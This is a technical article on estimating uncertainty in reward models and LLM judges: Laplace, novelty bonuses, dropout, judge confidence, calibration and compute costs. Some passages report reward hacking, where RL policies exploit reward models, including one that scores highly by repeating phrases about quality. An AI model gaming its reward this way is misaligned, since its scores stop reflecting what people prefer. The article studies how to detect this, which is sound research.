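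Without the penalty, the picks eventually got worse as n grew, because the selection increasingly favoured responses that the small model overrated. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation improved the picks considerably. The penalty also grew with n, as a useful uncertainty estimate should, since larger n produces more extreme picks.

The evidence is still indirect. A penalty on anything common among overrated responses, such as odd wording, might also have helped. The experiment doesn't show how closely the uncertainty tracks the size of the error on individual responses, and a 70-million-parameter model is tiny compared with the reward models that developers use. Yang and colleagues give an example of output that an estimator has to catch. After excessive reinforcement learning, a policy endlessly repeated phrases about quality and integrity, and the response scored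 7.1 from the reward model but −0.9 from the simulated annotator. They don't report the Laplace uncertainty for this response.

They also combined the method with ensembles, which improved results further. For K members with variances Λ₁, …, Λ_K, their formula for the variance of the average score is (1/K²) Σₖ Λₖ, which assumes that the members' errors are independent. It leaves out the disagreement between members. If two members score a response 5 and −5, each with a variance of 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.71. Treating the members as two equally plausible models gives 5.1. The second approach is better for finding missing data, especially since members that share pretraining and labels don't make independent errors.

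### Measuring how unusual an embedding is

A similar formula appears in Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. For a trained reward model, they compute

U(x, y) = b√(φᵀM⁻¹φ), with M = λI + Σφφᵀ

where the sum runs over every response in the training comparisons, preferred or rejected, and b is a scale factor. They derive it as a bound on the reward error of an infinitely wide network, up to a constant that they drop. The estimate is small if the training data contains many responses with similar embeddings and large if the embedding points in an unusual direction.

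Unlike H, M has no curvature weights and sums single embeddings instead of embedding differences. Because of the second change, U measures familiarity with the response rather than knowledge of what people prefer.

For example, suppose one coordinate of the embedding is +1 for formal responses and −1 for informal ones. The training set has 50 comparisons between two formal responses and 50 between two informal ones, so the labels give no evidence about which style people prefer. With λ = 1, the Laplace approximation gives an uncertainty of 2 for a comparison between a formal and an informal response that are otherwise alike. But M's diagonal entry for this coordinate is 201, because each of the 200 responses adds 1 to λ. Ignoring correlations with other coordinates, √((φ − φ′)ᵀM⁻¹(φ − φ′)) is only 0.14. More training pairs of this kind would reduce it further, even though they would give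 no evidence about which style people prefer.

The factor b depends on the dataset and could in theory make up for this. In the experiments, however, it is one tuned constant, so it can't identify the directions that the labels don't determine. This matters less for the intended use, detecting when a policy starts producing text unlike anything in the training data.

The evidence for that purpose is more direct than in the Laplace–LoRA experiment. Zhang, Ton and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter reward models, one for dialogue and one for summaries of Reddit posts. They used labels from simulated annotators with 13 billion parameters and flipped about 30% of the labels at random. They then trained policies for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, so that the policies would exploit the reward models as much as possible, and collected responses every ten steps. U rose as the gap between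 the reward model's score and the simulated annotator's score widened.

They compared it with an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are only slightly larger than the single 7-billion-parameter model. On summaries, the ensemble's spread didn't rise steadily with the gap, and using five members didn't help. They suggest this was because the smaller models were worse at learning the preferences. They also tried a Gaussian process, a flexible Bayesian model, on the embeddings of 2,000 training examples. It performed similarly on dialogue, but on summaries its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500, when the reward model's scores were still close to the simulated annotator's.

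These results show that U can serve as a warning of exploitation over a whole training run. They are weaker evidence about individual responses, because the samples come from many stages of training. The error and the strangeness of the text both grow during training, so anything else that grows during training, perhaps even response length, would also correlate with the error. Measuring the correlation between U and the error within each stage would better test whether U can rank the outputs of one policy.

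A further experiment used human preference data and subtracted a penalty based on U from each response's reward. GPT-4 judged the responses, and human annotators decided when its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. On 200 dialogue prompts, the policy trained with the penalty won 67 comparisons against the ordinarily trained policy and lost 54, a difference that chance could easily produce. On 100 summaries it won 50 and lost 30, which is stronger evidence of a benefit.

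Zhang, Ton and colleagues got better results from a training method that does use differences. It considers all head weights within a certain distance of the trained ones and optimizes the policy against the least favourable. For a policy whose average embedding differs from that of a set of reference responses by g, the worst case is

gᵀŵ − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The second term is the uncertainty of a comparison between the two averages, so anything the policy's responses share with the reference responses cancels. On summaries, this version beat one without reference responses 74 to 17. But the references were also good summaries, and the method pulls the policy towards them, so better uncertainty estimates may not explain the whole improvement.

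### Dropout sampling

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero, with a new random choice, or mask, at each step. Its original purpose is to prevent overfitting. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that leaving it on provides an uncertainty estimate. For a reward model the procedure is:

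1. Train the reward model with dropout.
2. Leave dropout on and draw a random mask.
3. Score both responses with the same mask, and compute the preference probability.
4. Repeat with new masks, perhaps 20 times or more.
5. Take the average probability as the prediction and the variance as the uncertainty.

In step 3, both responses have to use the same dropout mask, just as they have to use the same epistemic index. This needs some care because standard software draws a separate mask for every item in a batch.

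Dropping a unit is equivalent to setting a column of the next weight matrix to zero. Dropout therefore defines a probability distribution over weight matrices in which each column either has its trained values or is zero. Gal and Ghahramani prove that training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimizes the KL divergence between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of unknown functions. Under this interpretation, each pass with dropout uses weights drawn from an approximate posterior, and the spread of the outputs measures epistemic uncertainty.

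One of their demonstrations used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far outside the range of the training data, an ordinary network confidently predicted an absurd value. With dropout sampling, the prediction was still absurd, but the spread was wide enough to show that it was unreliable. But the width depended heavily on the network. To make the uncertainty visible, they plotted two standard deviations for a network with ReLU units and eight for one with tanh units.

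The method needs no extra parameters and works on any model trained with dropout. If the backbone was trained without dropout, the posterior interpretation does not apply, because the weights were never adjusted to the masks. Turning dropout on afterwards then mainly measures how robust the network is to having units removed.

### Dropout in a DPO-trained policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) combined DPO with dropout to estimate uncertainty. They chose dropout because training a language model leaves little memory for other estimators, and DPO because they wanted to measure the uncertainty of the model that makes the decisions rather than that of a stand-in.

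A DPO policy contains a reward implicitly. In RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward r is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the starting policy. Z(x) is practically impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. DPO puts the difference between two implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly.

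For example, suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised one response's log-probability from −50 to −40 and lowered another's from −45 to −50. The first response then leads by 0.1 × (10 + 5) = 1.5 points and has a 0.82 probability of being preferred. With dropout on, each mask gives slightly different log-probabilities and therefore a different lead.

*RewardUQ* describes a version with a single dropout layer, just before the language-modelling head, which turns the final embedding into next-token probabilities. Training draws one mask per comparison and applies it to both responses. To estimate uncertainty, the method draws 20 masks and computes the mean and standard deviation of each response's implicit reward. The masks affect only the last step, so the backbone doesn't have to run again for each one. For the same reason, the masks don't represent any uncertainty about the backbone's weights,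 even though DPO trains those weights.

Longer responses tend to look more uncertain under dropout, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens and the noise from dropout adds up too. If every token position has its own mask, as in a standard dropout layer, and each token contributes about the same noise, a 400-token response has twice the standard deviation of a 100-token one. With one mask for the whole response, the effects on different tokens can all have the same sign, and the ratio can be as high as four. Using a single mask for all tokens of both responses is closer to the idea of one complete reward function, but it doesn't remove the effect of length. Developers should therefore check that the estimate measures more than length.

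*RewardUQ* again adds separate uncertainties for the two responses. If both responses were scored with the same dropout masks, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores could be computed directly from the same outputs.

### Does the spread reflect the amount of data?

Ian Osband, one of the researchers who developed the epinet, objected that the spread from dropout depends on the dropout rate and need not shrink as data accumulates. The problem is easiest to see with a single linear head. If dropout with rate q acts on the embedding just before the head, and the remaining units are scaled up by 1/(1 − q) as usual, the variance of a score difference is

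Var[d] = q/(1 − q) · Σⱼ wⱼ²(φⱼ − φ′ⱼ)²

The dropout variance has the same form as the Laplace variance, but with a diagonal matrix of squared weights in place of H⁻¹. The formula doesn't include the number of training comparisons, and the data can affect the variance only by changing the trained weights.

With H = diag(9, 1) as before, trained weights of (1, 1) and a dropout rate of 10%, the dropout uncertainty is 0.33 for both the comparison along (1, 0) and the one along (0, 1). The Laplace uncertainties are 0.33 and 1. If weight decay has kept the second weight at 0.1 because few labels bear on it, the dropout uncertainty along (0, 1) falls to 0.033. Dropout then ranks the two comparisons in the wrong order, giving the lower uncertainty to the one with less data.

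The example from the epinet section, in which we measure one unknown weight n times, shows what happens over time. With dropout, the estimate is a trained value m with probability 1 − q and zero with probability q. If the noise and the prior both have a variance of 1, minimizing the loss that Gal and Ghahramani derive gives

m = nȳ / (n + 1)

where ȳ is the average measurement. The spread is m√(q(1 − q)). The table compares it with the exact posterior for ȳ = 1.

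| Measurements | Exact spread | Dropout at 10% | Dropout at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 9,999 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The spread from dropout starts at zero, rises as the weight grows, and then stays constant as more data arrives. This is consistent with Gal and Ghahramani's theorem. Training finds the closest match to the posterior among distributions in which the weight is either m or zero, and with a fixed dropout rate, these distributions are narrow only if m is close to zero.

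Tuning the dropout rate can correct the overall scale of the uncertainty for a particular dataset. *RewardUQ* tried rates of 1%, 5% and 10% for each of six base models and chose 10% for four of them and 5% for the other two. Since 10% was the highest rate it tried, a higher one might have scored better. But the right rate falls as the data grows. In the table, a rate of 10% is about right after nine measurements and a rate of 1% after 99, and a rate tuned on a thousand labels will be too high once there are a hundred thousand. A single rate also can't suit both the directions that the data covers well and those it barely covers, and choosing what to label depends on telling them apart.

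A second reply is to learn the dropout rate, possibly a separate one for each unit. This fits the theory, because Gal and Ghahramani treat the probabilities of keeping units as parameters of the approximating distribution. In the one-weight example, the approximation is closest to the posterior when the odds of dropping the weight equal the posterior density at zero divided by the density at m. After nine measurements, the best rate is 1.7%, which gives a spread of 0.12, well below the exact value of 0.32. After 99 measurements, the rate and the spread are both practically zero. Learning the rate therefore makes the spread shrink, but much too fast, because zero soon becomes implausible while many values near m remain plausible.

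Dropout may work better in real networks than in these examples. With dropout in many layers, the masks interact with the network's nonlinear units, and the spread can grow on unfamiliar inputs, as in the carbon dioxide demonstration. A spread on the wrong scale can still rank examples usefully. In the BERT experiments, choosing examples by dropout variance reduced the number of labels needed. The objection is most serious when the only dropout layer sits just before the output, as in the DPO version, because little of the network remains after the mask to make the spread depend on the data.

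Developers can test for the problem by training the model twice with the same dropout rate, once on a random quarter of the comparisons and once on all of them. On familiar test comparisons, the standard deviation of the score difference should be roughly half as large for the model trained on all the comparisons, because it normally falls with the square root of the number of labels. If the standard deviation hardly changes, it mostly reflects the dropout rate and the size of the weights.

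## Confidence stated by generative judges

The estimators described so far all need access to a model's weights or activations. A generative judge is a language model that compares or grades responses in words, so a developer can ask it to state its confidence along with its verdict. This adds one line to the prompt and works with closed models. But nothing in the method links the stated confidence to missing data, so it is harder to interpret than disagreement among the members of an ensemble.

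### From verdicts to rewards

Some judges grade a single response, and the grade can serve directly as the reward. Others choose between two responses. To train a policy with a pairwise judge, developers can sample several responses to each prompt, have the judge compare them in pairs, and reward each response according to how many comparisons it wins.

If the judge also gives a probability p that people prefer the first response, the Bradley-Terry model converts it to a reward difference of log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a difference of 2.2, and 0.6 to a difference of 0.4. However, a judge's probabilities may not fit any set of rewards. If response A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8, each has odds of 4 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model then requires odds of 16 to 1 for A against C, which is a probability of 0.94. A scalar reward model always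 satisfies this condition, but a judge may not, because it can give any probability for the third pair.

Large developers already train models with generative judges. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report that DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models for V4 and has the policy itself grade responses against a rubric. The judge used to train another large model, Kimi K3, writes a rubric and ranks candidate responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the developers don't say in their reports whether these scores are calibrated.

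### Four ways to get a confidence

- The judge writes a number next to its verdict. This is its verbalized confidence.
- A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The developer reads off the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" at the point where the verdict comes, and rescales them to add up to 1.
- The developer asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts how often each response wins.
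- The developer trains a linear probe, a weighted sum of the judge's internal activations, to predict whether the verdict is right.

A prompt for the first method could read:

> Here are a request and two responses to it. Which response would most people prefer? Compare them carefully and point out anything you are unsure about. End with one line giving the number of the response you chose (1 or 2) and the percent chance that your choice is right.

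Suppose a judge compares two responses to a request to multiply 21343 by 39414. One is 841,213,002, which is correct, and the other is 841,313,002. With the correct response first, the judge chooses it and states 90% confidence. After a swap, the judge again chooses the first response, which is now the wrong one, and states 70% confidence. This gives the correct response a probability of 0.30, so its average probability over the two orders is 0.60.

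For the second method, suppose the token "1" has a probability of 0.90 and the token "2" has 0.03. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives the correct answer 0.97. After the swap, the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.11, so the correct answer, now second, gets 0.12. With repeated samples, the correct answer wins 9 times out of 10 in the first order and 4 times out of 10 in the second. These numbers are made up, but judges often favour one position.

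| Method | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Verdict token | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Ten samples per order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

When the answers are shown in only one order, all three methods overstate how much the judge can tell about them. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the two token probabilities, as in the table, and uses the entropy of the average as the uncertainty. Entropy is highest at 0.5, so disagreement between the orders raises the uncertainty. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.67 in the example. This cancels the position bias exactly if the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds in both orders, but two readings are usually not enough to confirm that.

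The verdict-token method needs a prompt that asks for the verdict straight away. If the judge first writes reasoning in favour of response 1, the token "1" is nearly certain to follow, however poor the reasoning is. Sampling repeatedly avoids this problem, but ten samples give only a rough estimate. If a response wins 7 times out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is about 35% to 93%.

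### Overconfidence in 14 judges

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of responses to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one response is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Each judge stated a confidence from 0 to 100 in a single run without sampling randomness, then gave ten verdicts with randomness switched on. For eight of the models, the researchers also read the verdict token. The table shows five of these eight.

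| Judge | Accuracy with stated confidence | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, verdict token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o did no better than chance, yet its stated confidence was typically close to 90%. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the three methods for six of the eight judges, though it was still far too high. The weaker judges were also the most overconfident, which is a problem because reliable confidence estimates matter most for them.

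The better judges were more accurate when they stated high confidence. GPT-4.1 gave a confidence within 10 points of either end of the scale for 38% of the pairs and was right on 83% of those, compared with 63% of all pairs. Llama 3.3 did so for 43% of the pairs and was right on only 54% of those.

Some judges did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. Mistral-Nemo was right on 20% of the pairs and GPT-4.1-nano on 27%. Tian and colleagues don't explain this. Either the wrong responses systematically mislead weak judges, or the evaluation counted unusable answers as mistakes. If it counted them as mistakes, the reported calibration errors for those judges are too large, so the worst figures in the study deserve some scepticism.

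A low calibration error doesn't show that a judge's confidence can separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Badshah and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge on human preferences from three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, its written confidence had an ECE of 0.146, compared with 0.239 for the confidence taken from its verdict token. But the AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.50, which is chance level, for the written confidence and 0.66 for the token. The other two benchmarks showed the same pattern, with the written confidence closer to the judge's average accuracy but uninformative about which verdicts were wrong.

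*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports results for 490 pairs in which a judge wrote the probability that response A is better. These probabilities were informative mainly near the ends of the scale. A won 76% of the time when the judge wrote more than 0.8 (0.88 on average) and 12% of the time when it wrote less than 0.2. Across the three middle bins, the average probability rose from 0.29 to 0.69, but A won 41%, 53% and 46% of the time. The verdict token's probability was a worse guide, as A won only 61% of the time when it averaged 0.98.

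### What a probe adds

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tried to get a better confidence from the judge's activations. They take the activation vector h at the last token, from a layer near the middle of the network, and compute

c = wᵀh + b

cut off at 0 and 1. They fit w and b on 4,000 verdicts that they know to be right or wrong, by minimizing the Brier score. The judge itself doesn't change. Half of the verdicts concern human preferences, and the other half concern questions with a correct answer. Both halves come from a dataset called PPE.

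The table gives the ECE for two of the eight judges. JudgeBench and RewardBench were not part of the probe's training data.

| Test data | Judge | Stated confidence | Majority of ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
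| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe does well on the first two datasets and badly on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues point out that RewardBench is easy. The two judges are right on about 90% or more of its pairs, so a judge that always gives a confidence near 100% looks well calibrated there. The probe was trained on harder comparisons, and its confidence on RewardBench is too low. Confidence estimated from agreement among repeated samples was too high for the Llama judges and too low for the Qwen judges.

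Most of the probe's advantage seems to come from getting the average level of confidence right. On JudgeBench, its AUROC for identifying correct verdicts ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, compared with 0.47 to 0.69 for the written confidence. For five of the seven, the probe was ahead by less than 0.02. The comparison also favors the probe because it was trained on 4,000 labels, while the written confidence used none. A fairer test would use the same labels to correct the written confidence. The probe may still be worth having because it takes almost no compute to run, but it needs access to the judge's activations and may need retraining whenever the judge changes.

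### The same answer with a different confidence

A good uncertainty estimate should depend on the comparison and on what the model has learned, not on how the developer phrases the request. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets of factual questions. They kept each model's answer, its written confidence and the correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured the answer's token probability.

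The same answers had an average token probability of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asks for a guess and a probability. Token probability also separated correct from incorrect answers better after the original prompt, with an AUROC of 0.76 rather than 0.57. The written confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so it was better than token probability after the bare question but worse after the original prompt.

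The experiment used short free-text answers, but judging is more like answering a multiple-choice question. When Kim and Kang had the models answer with a letter, the AUROC changed by only 0.04 on average and the ranking of the methods never changed. The calibration error still changed a lot for one of the five models. The effect on judges is therefore probably smaller, though nobody has repeated the experiment with preference pairs.

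Written confidence is similarly sensitive to how an answer is spelled. Kim and Kang also gave the models ready-made answers and asked only for the probability. Confidence rose by 0.11 when they replaced one correct spelling of an answer with a more common one, but by only 0.06 when they replaced a plausible wrong answer with the correct one. This matters for judges because they always rate text that someone else supplies.

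The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. Radharapu and colleagues compared four prompts on four Llama judges. They measured calibration with the Kuiper statistic, which sorts judgments by confidence, keeps a running total of the gaps between confidence and correctness, and takes the range of that total. Inviting the judge to express uncertainty in its reasoning improved calibration for three of the judges and worsened it for the fourth, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for judging. Asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 gave better calibration than a scale from 0 to 1 in six of eight comparisons. For the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama, the error was 0.26 with the worst prompt and 0.14 with the best. The prompts that invited uncertainty also defined confidence in slightly different words from those that didn't, so the invitation may not account for all of the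 improvement.

### Newer judges

The most recent results on closed models come from Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Ten flagship models judged whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources, one text at a time. Hsiao compared an ordinary request for a confidence with one that also included a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both verdicts before choosing. The table shows the calibration error, computed with the same number of judgments in each bin.

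| Judge | Ordinary prompt | With both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.112 | 0.044 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.127 | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.102 | 0.081 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.131 | 0.112 |

The warning accounts for almost all of the improvement. Having the judges argue both sides without the warning hardly changed the calibration error, though it made them use more of the scale. The additions lowered the older models' accuracy by nearly two points and raised that of the newer ones slightly.

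With an ordinary prompt, the newer models in the table are not consistently better calibrated than GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have larger calibration errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a slightly smaller one. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions that don't involve judging, also found that newer models were not always better calibrated, and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none of them gives a calibration result, so developers can't look it up there.

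For closed models, written confidence is increasingly the only cheap option. Hsiao found that GPT-5.4 returns token probabilities only in some configurations, and only for the top five tokens. Google stopped offering token probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. Where the two methods could still be compared, on summaries rated by experts, written confidence from the GPT-5 models did better on the more subjective criteria than a score computed from token probabilities. The result was reversed for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The comparison covered only four models, so it is weak evidence for a general trend.

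### Is it epistemic?

Hsiao's warning changes the stated confidence without giving the judge any new information about the texts, so the number must at least partly reflect a habit of expression. A developer can correct that habit. More fundamentally, though, even a perfectly calibrated confidence doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty.

A calibrated confidence of 50% is as ambiguous as a reward model's output of 0.5. It could mean that annotators are split, as they are over the necklaces, or that the judge can't calculate a product.

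Training a judge to state calibrated confidence doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Radharapu and colleagues mention several projects that fine-tune models to do this, including one for judges. If the training minimizes the Brier score, the best possible judge states the true probability that its verdict matches the label. An ordinary reward model is already trained to estimate this probability, which reflects both kinds of uncertainty.

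Stated confidence also has no built-in link to the amount of preference data. If developers collect 10,000 new labels on medical questions, an ensemble trained on them should disagree less about such questions, but a prompted judge will give the same confidence as before because its weights haven't changed. Fine-tuning the judge on the labels would change its answers, but might only make it sound surer about everything. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that post-training tends to make language models less calibrated, even when it makes them more accurate.

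Repeated verdicts from a generative judge resemble an ensemble, but they all come from the same weights. How much they disagree depends on the sampling temperature, much as the spread from dropout depends on the dropout rate. At temperature zero the verdicts are normally identical, so the judge appears certain for every input.

JudgeBench partly tests whether stated confidence reflects a judge's own limits. One response in each pair is objectively correct, so any justified doubt must come from those limits rather than from disagreement among annotators. Stated confidence is at best a weak signal of them, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.69. The limits tested are also in the judge's ability to solve problems, which more preference labels might not improve.

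Finally, a judge's stated confidence is an estimate of the judge's own uncertainty. A developer who wants to improve a separate scalar reward model learns which comparisons are hard for the judge, and these may not be the ones missing from the reward model's training data.

### What a judge can do that a head can't

The strongest argument for using a judge is that it can reason through a problem. It can carry out a multiplication and find the wrong digit, even where a reward model's backbone gives the correct and incorrect answers nearly the same embedding. It can also detect that a response cites a law from the wrong country, or that the request is ambiguous. Its confidence can then depend on facts that a scalar head never represents, so it may make sense to pass a reward model's doubtful cases to a judge.

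There is some evidence that a judge's stated confidence contains more information than its token probabilities. Hsiao cites experiments on open-weight models in which stated confidence reflected a richer internal assessment of the answer. Researchers can't run the same check on closed models.

A generative judge could also express in words the distinction that a single number loses. A developer might ask it what share of people would prefer the first response, and separately how far off that estimate could be. For the necklaces, a good judge would answer "about half" with a small margin. For a product that it couldn't verify, it should answer that nearly everyone would prefer the same response but that it can't determine which. None of the studies above tests such a prompt. Testing one would require comparisons with several labels each, or an oracle labeller. The second answer could also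 be as sensitive to wording as the first.

### Correcting overconfidence with a few labels

A small labelled set can fix the scale of the confidence. The usual method is Platt scaling:

1. Draw comparisons at random from the data on which the judge will work, and have people label them.
2. Run the judge on each comparison in both orders, with the final prompt, and combine the two results into one verdict with a confidence c.
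3. Replace any confidence of 100% with 99%, because its log-odds would be infinite.
4. Fit two numbers, a and b, by logistic regression, so that σ(a · log(c / (1 − c)) + b) predicts whether the verdict matches the label.
5. Freeze a and b, and check the result on labels that played no part in the fit.

Suppose verdicts with a stated confidence of 95% are right 75% of the time, and those with a stated confidence of 70% are right 60% of the time. Then a = 0.33 and b = 0.13, and a stated confidence of 85% becomes 67%. When a is below 1, the judge's stated confidence exaggerates the differences between easy and hard comparisons.

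About a hundred labels are enough for a rough correction. If 75 of 100 verdicts at one confidence level are right, the true accuracy at that level is probably between 66% and 82%. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that their judge reached its best quality with about a hundred labels, though they used 1,024 for the version that trained a policy.

When a is positive, the correction keeps the order of the confidences, so it can't improve the AUROC. For the 7-billion-parameter judge that Badshah and colleagues tested, a would be close to zero, and the correction would give every verdict a confidence near the judge's average accuracy. If a judge writes 90% for half of all comparisons, no correction can separate the correct verdicts from the wrong ones within that half.

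Badshah and colleagues instead use the labels to find a confidence threshold above which developers can accept verdicts without checking them. For a maximum error rate of 10%, each correct accepted verdict in the labelled set adds 0.1 to a total and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. They choose the lowest threshold at which the total is at least 1, which takes 10 correct verdicts if none are wrong and 55 if five are wrong. The rule guarantees an average error rate of at most 10% among accepted verdicts if new comparisons come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. In their tests the actual rate was just under 10%.

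That condition fails during reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps changing. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for the company that built the judge they tested, trained a small policy on mathematics problems. The judge has a trained output layer that gives probabilities directly, and they corrected these probabilities with Platt scaling before the policy's training began. On the policy's own answers, the judge's ECE was 0.074. A judge with the same backbone, prompt and correction, but with ordinary verdict-token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.141. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the first judge still gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were correct 17% of the time.

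Developers should collect some fresh labels as the policy changes, and refit the correction after any change to the prompt. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token probabilities in one context did not carry over to another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a correction carries over to a new domain.

A second annotator's label on each comparison would also show where the judge's uncertainty comes from. If the two annotators disagree on 46% of the comparisons with a corrected confidence of 60%, the uncertainty mostly reflects differences in taste, but if they disagree on only 10%, most of it comes from the judge's limited ability to identify the better response.

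## What each estimator costs

The compute needed for an uncertainty estimate depends mostly on how many times the backbone runs for each response, because the backbone does nearly all the arithmetic in a reward model. Small heads and last-layer Laplace approximations reuse a single backbone pass, while every full copy of the model and every LoRA adapter needs its own. A generative judge also has to process each pair of responses together and generate text about the pair.

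### One batch for every estimator

To compare the estimators, suppose that a developer wants an uncertainty for every possible comparison in one batch, under these assumptions:

- The reward model has 8 billion parameters, an embedding width of 4,096 and 16-bit weights, which take up 16 GB.
- The batch has 64 prompts with 16 candidate responses each, as in the system of Asghari and colleagues. That makes 1,024 responses and 7,680 pairs, 120 for each prompt.
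- A prompt has 100 tokens and a response has 400.
- The model needs two operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion. This leaves out a small extra cost for attention.
- One GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second.

Scoring the batch once then takes 8.2 quadrillion operations and 20 seconds. The table shows what each estimator requires with the adapter, head and mask settings from *RewardUQ*. All the table's figures are calculated from the assumptions, not measured.

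| Estimator | Extra parameters | Extra memory | Training runs | Backbone passes | Operations (quadrillions) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | – | – | 1 | 1,024 | 8.2 | 20 s |
| 5 full copies | 32 billion | 64 GB | 5 | 5,120 | 41 | 102 s |
| 8 LoRA adapters, rank 16 | 349 million | 0.7 GB | 8 | 8,192 | 66 | 165 s |
| 20 heads, width 128 | 11 million | 22 MB | 1 | 1,024 | 8.2 | 20 s |
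| Laplace matrix | none | 67 MB | 1 | 1,024 | 8.2 | 20 s |
| 20 dropout masks in a DPO policy | none | 16 GB | 1 | 2,048 | 26 | 66 s |
| Judge, every pair in both orders | 8 billion | 16 GB | 0 | 15,360 | 320 | 13 min |

Real systems are slower. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 GPUs to generate 12.5 million short answers and score them with two reward models, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. That is 0.2 seconds per answer, ten times the budget for scoring one response, but it includes the time to generate the answers with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

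### Full copies and adapters

Five full copies take up 80 GB in total. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) notes that all of them have to be on the GPUs at once.

 

A developer scoring a large batch doesn't have to hold every copy in memory at once. They can load one copy, score all 1,024 responses, and then load the next. At an assumed 20 GB per second, each swap takes 0.8 seconds, which is little compared with the 20 seconds of scoring. Swapping is less practical during reinforcement learning, when the policy and its optimizer need the same memory. Zhang, Ton and colleagues consider full ensembles impractical for large models for this reason.

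LoRA adapters solve the memory problem. Suppose the model has 36 layers, and each layer has two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, two of 4,096 × 1,024 and three of 4,096 × 12,288. A rank-16 adapter on all of them has about 44 million parameters, so eight adapters add 4.4% to the model. Training also takes much less memory. With Adam, full fine-tuning needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB, while an adapter needs 16 GB for the frozen weights and another 0.7 GB. Both figures exclude activations.

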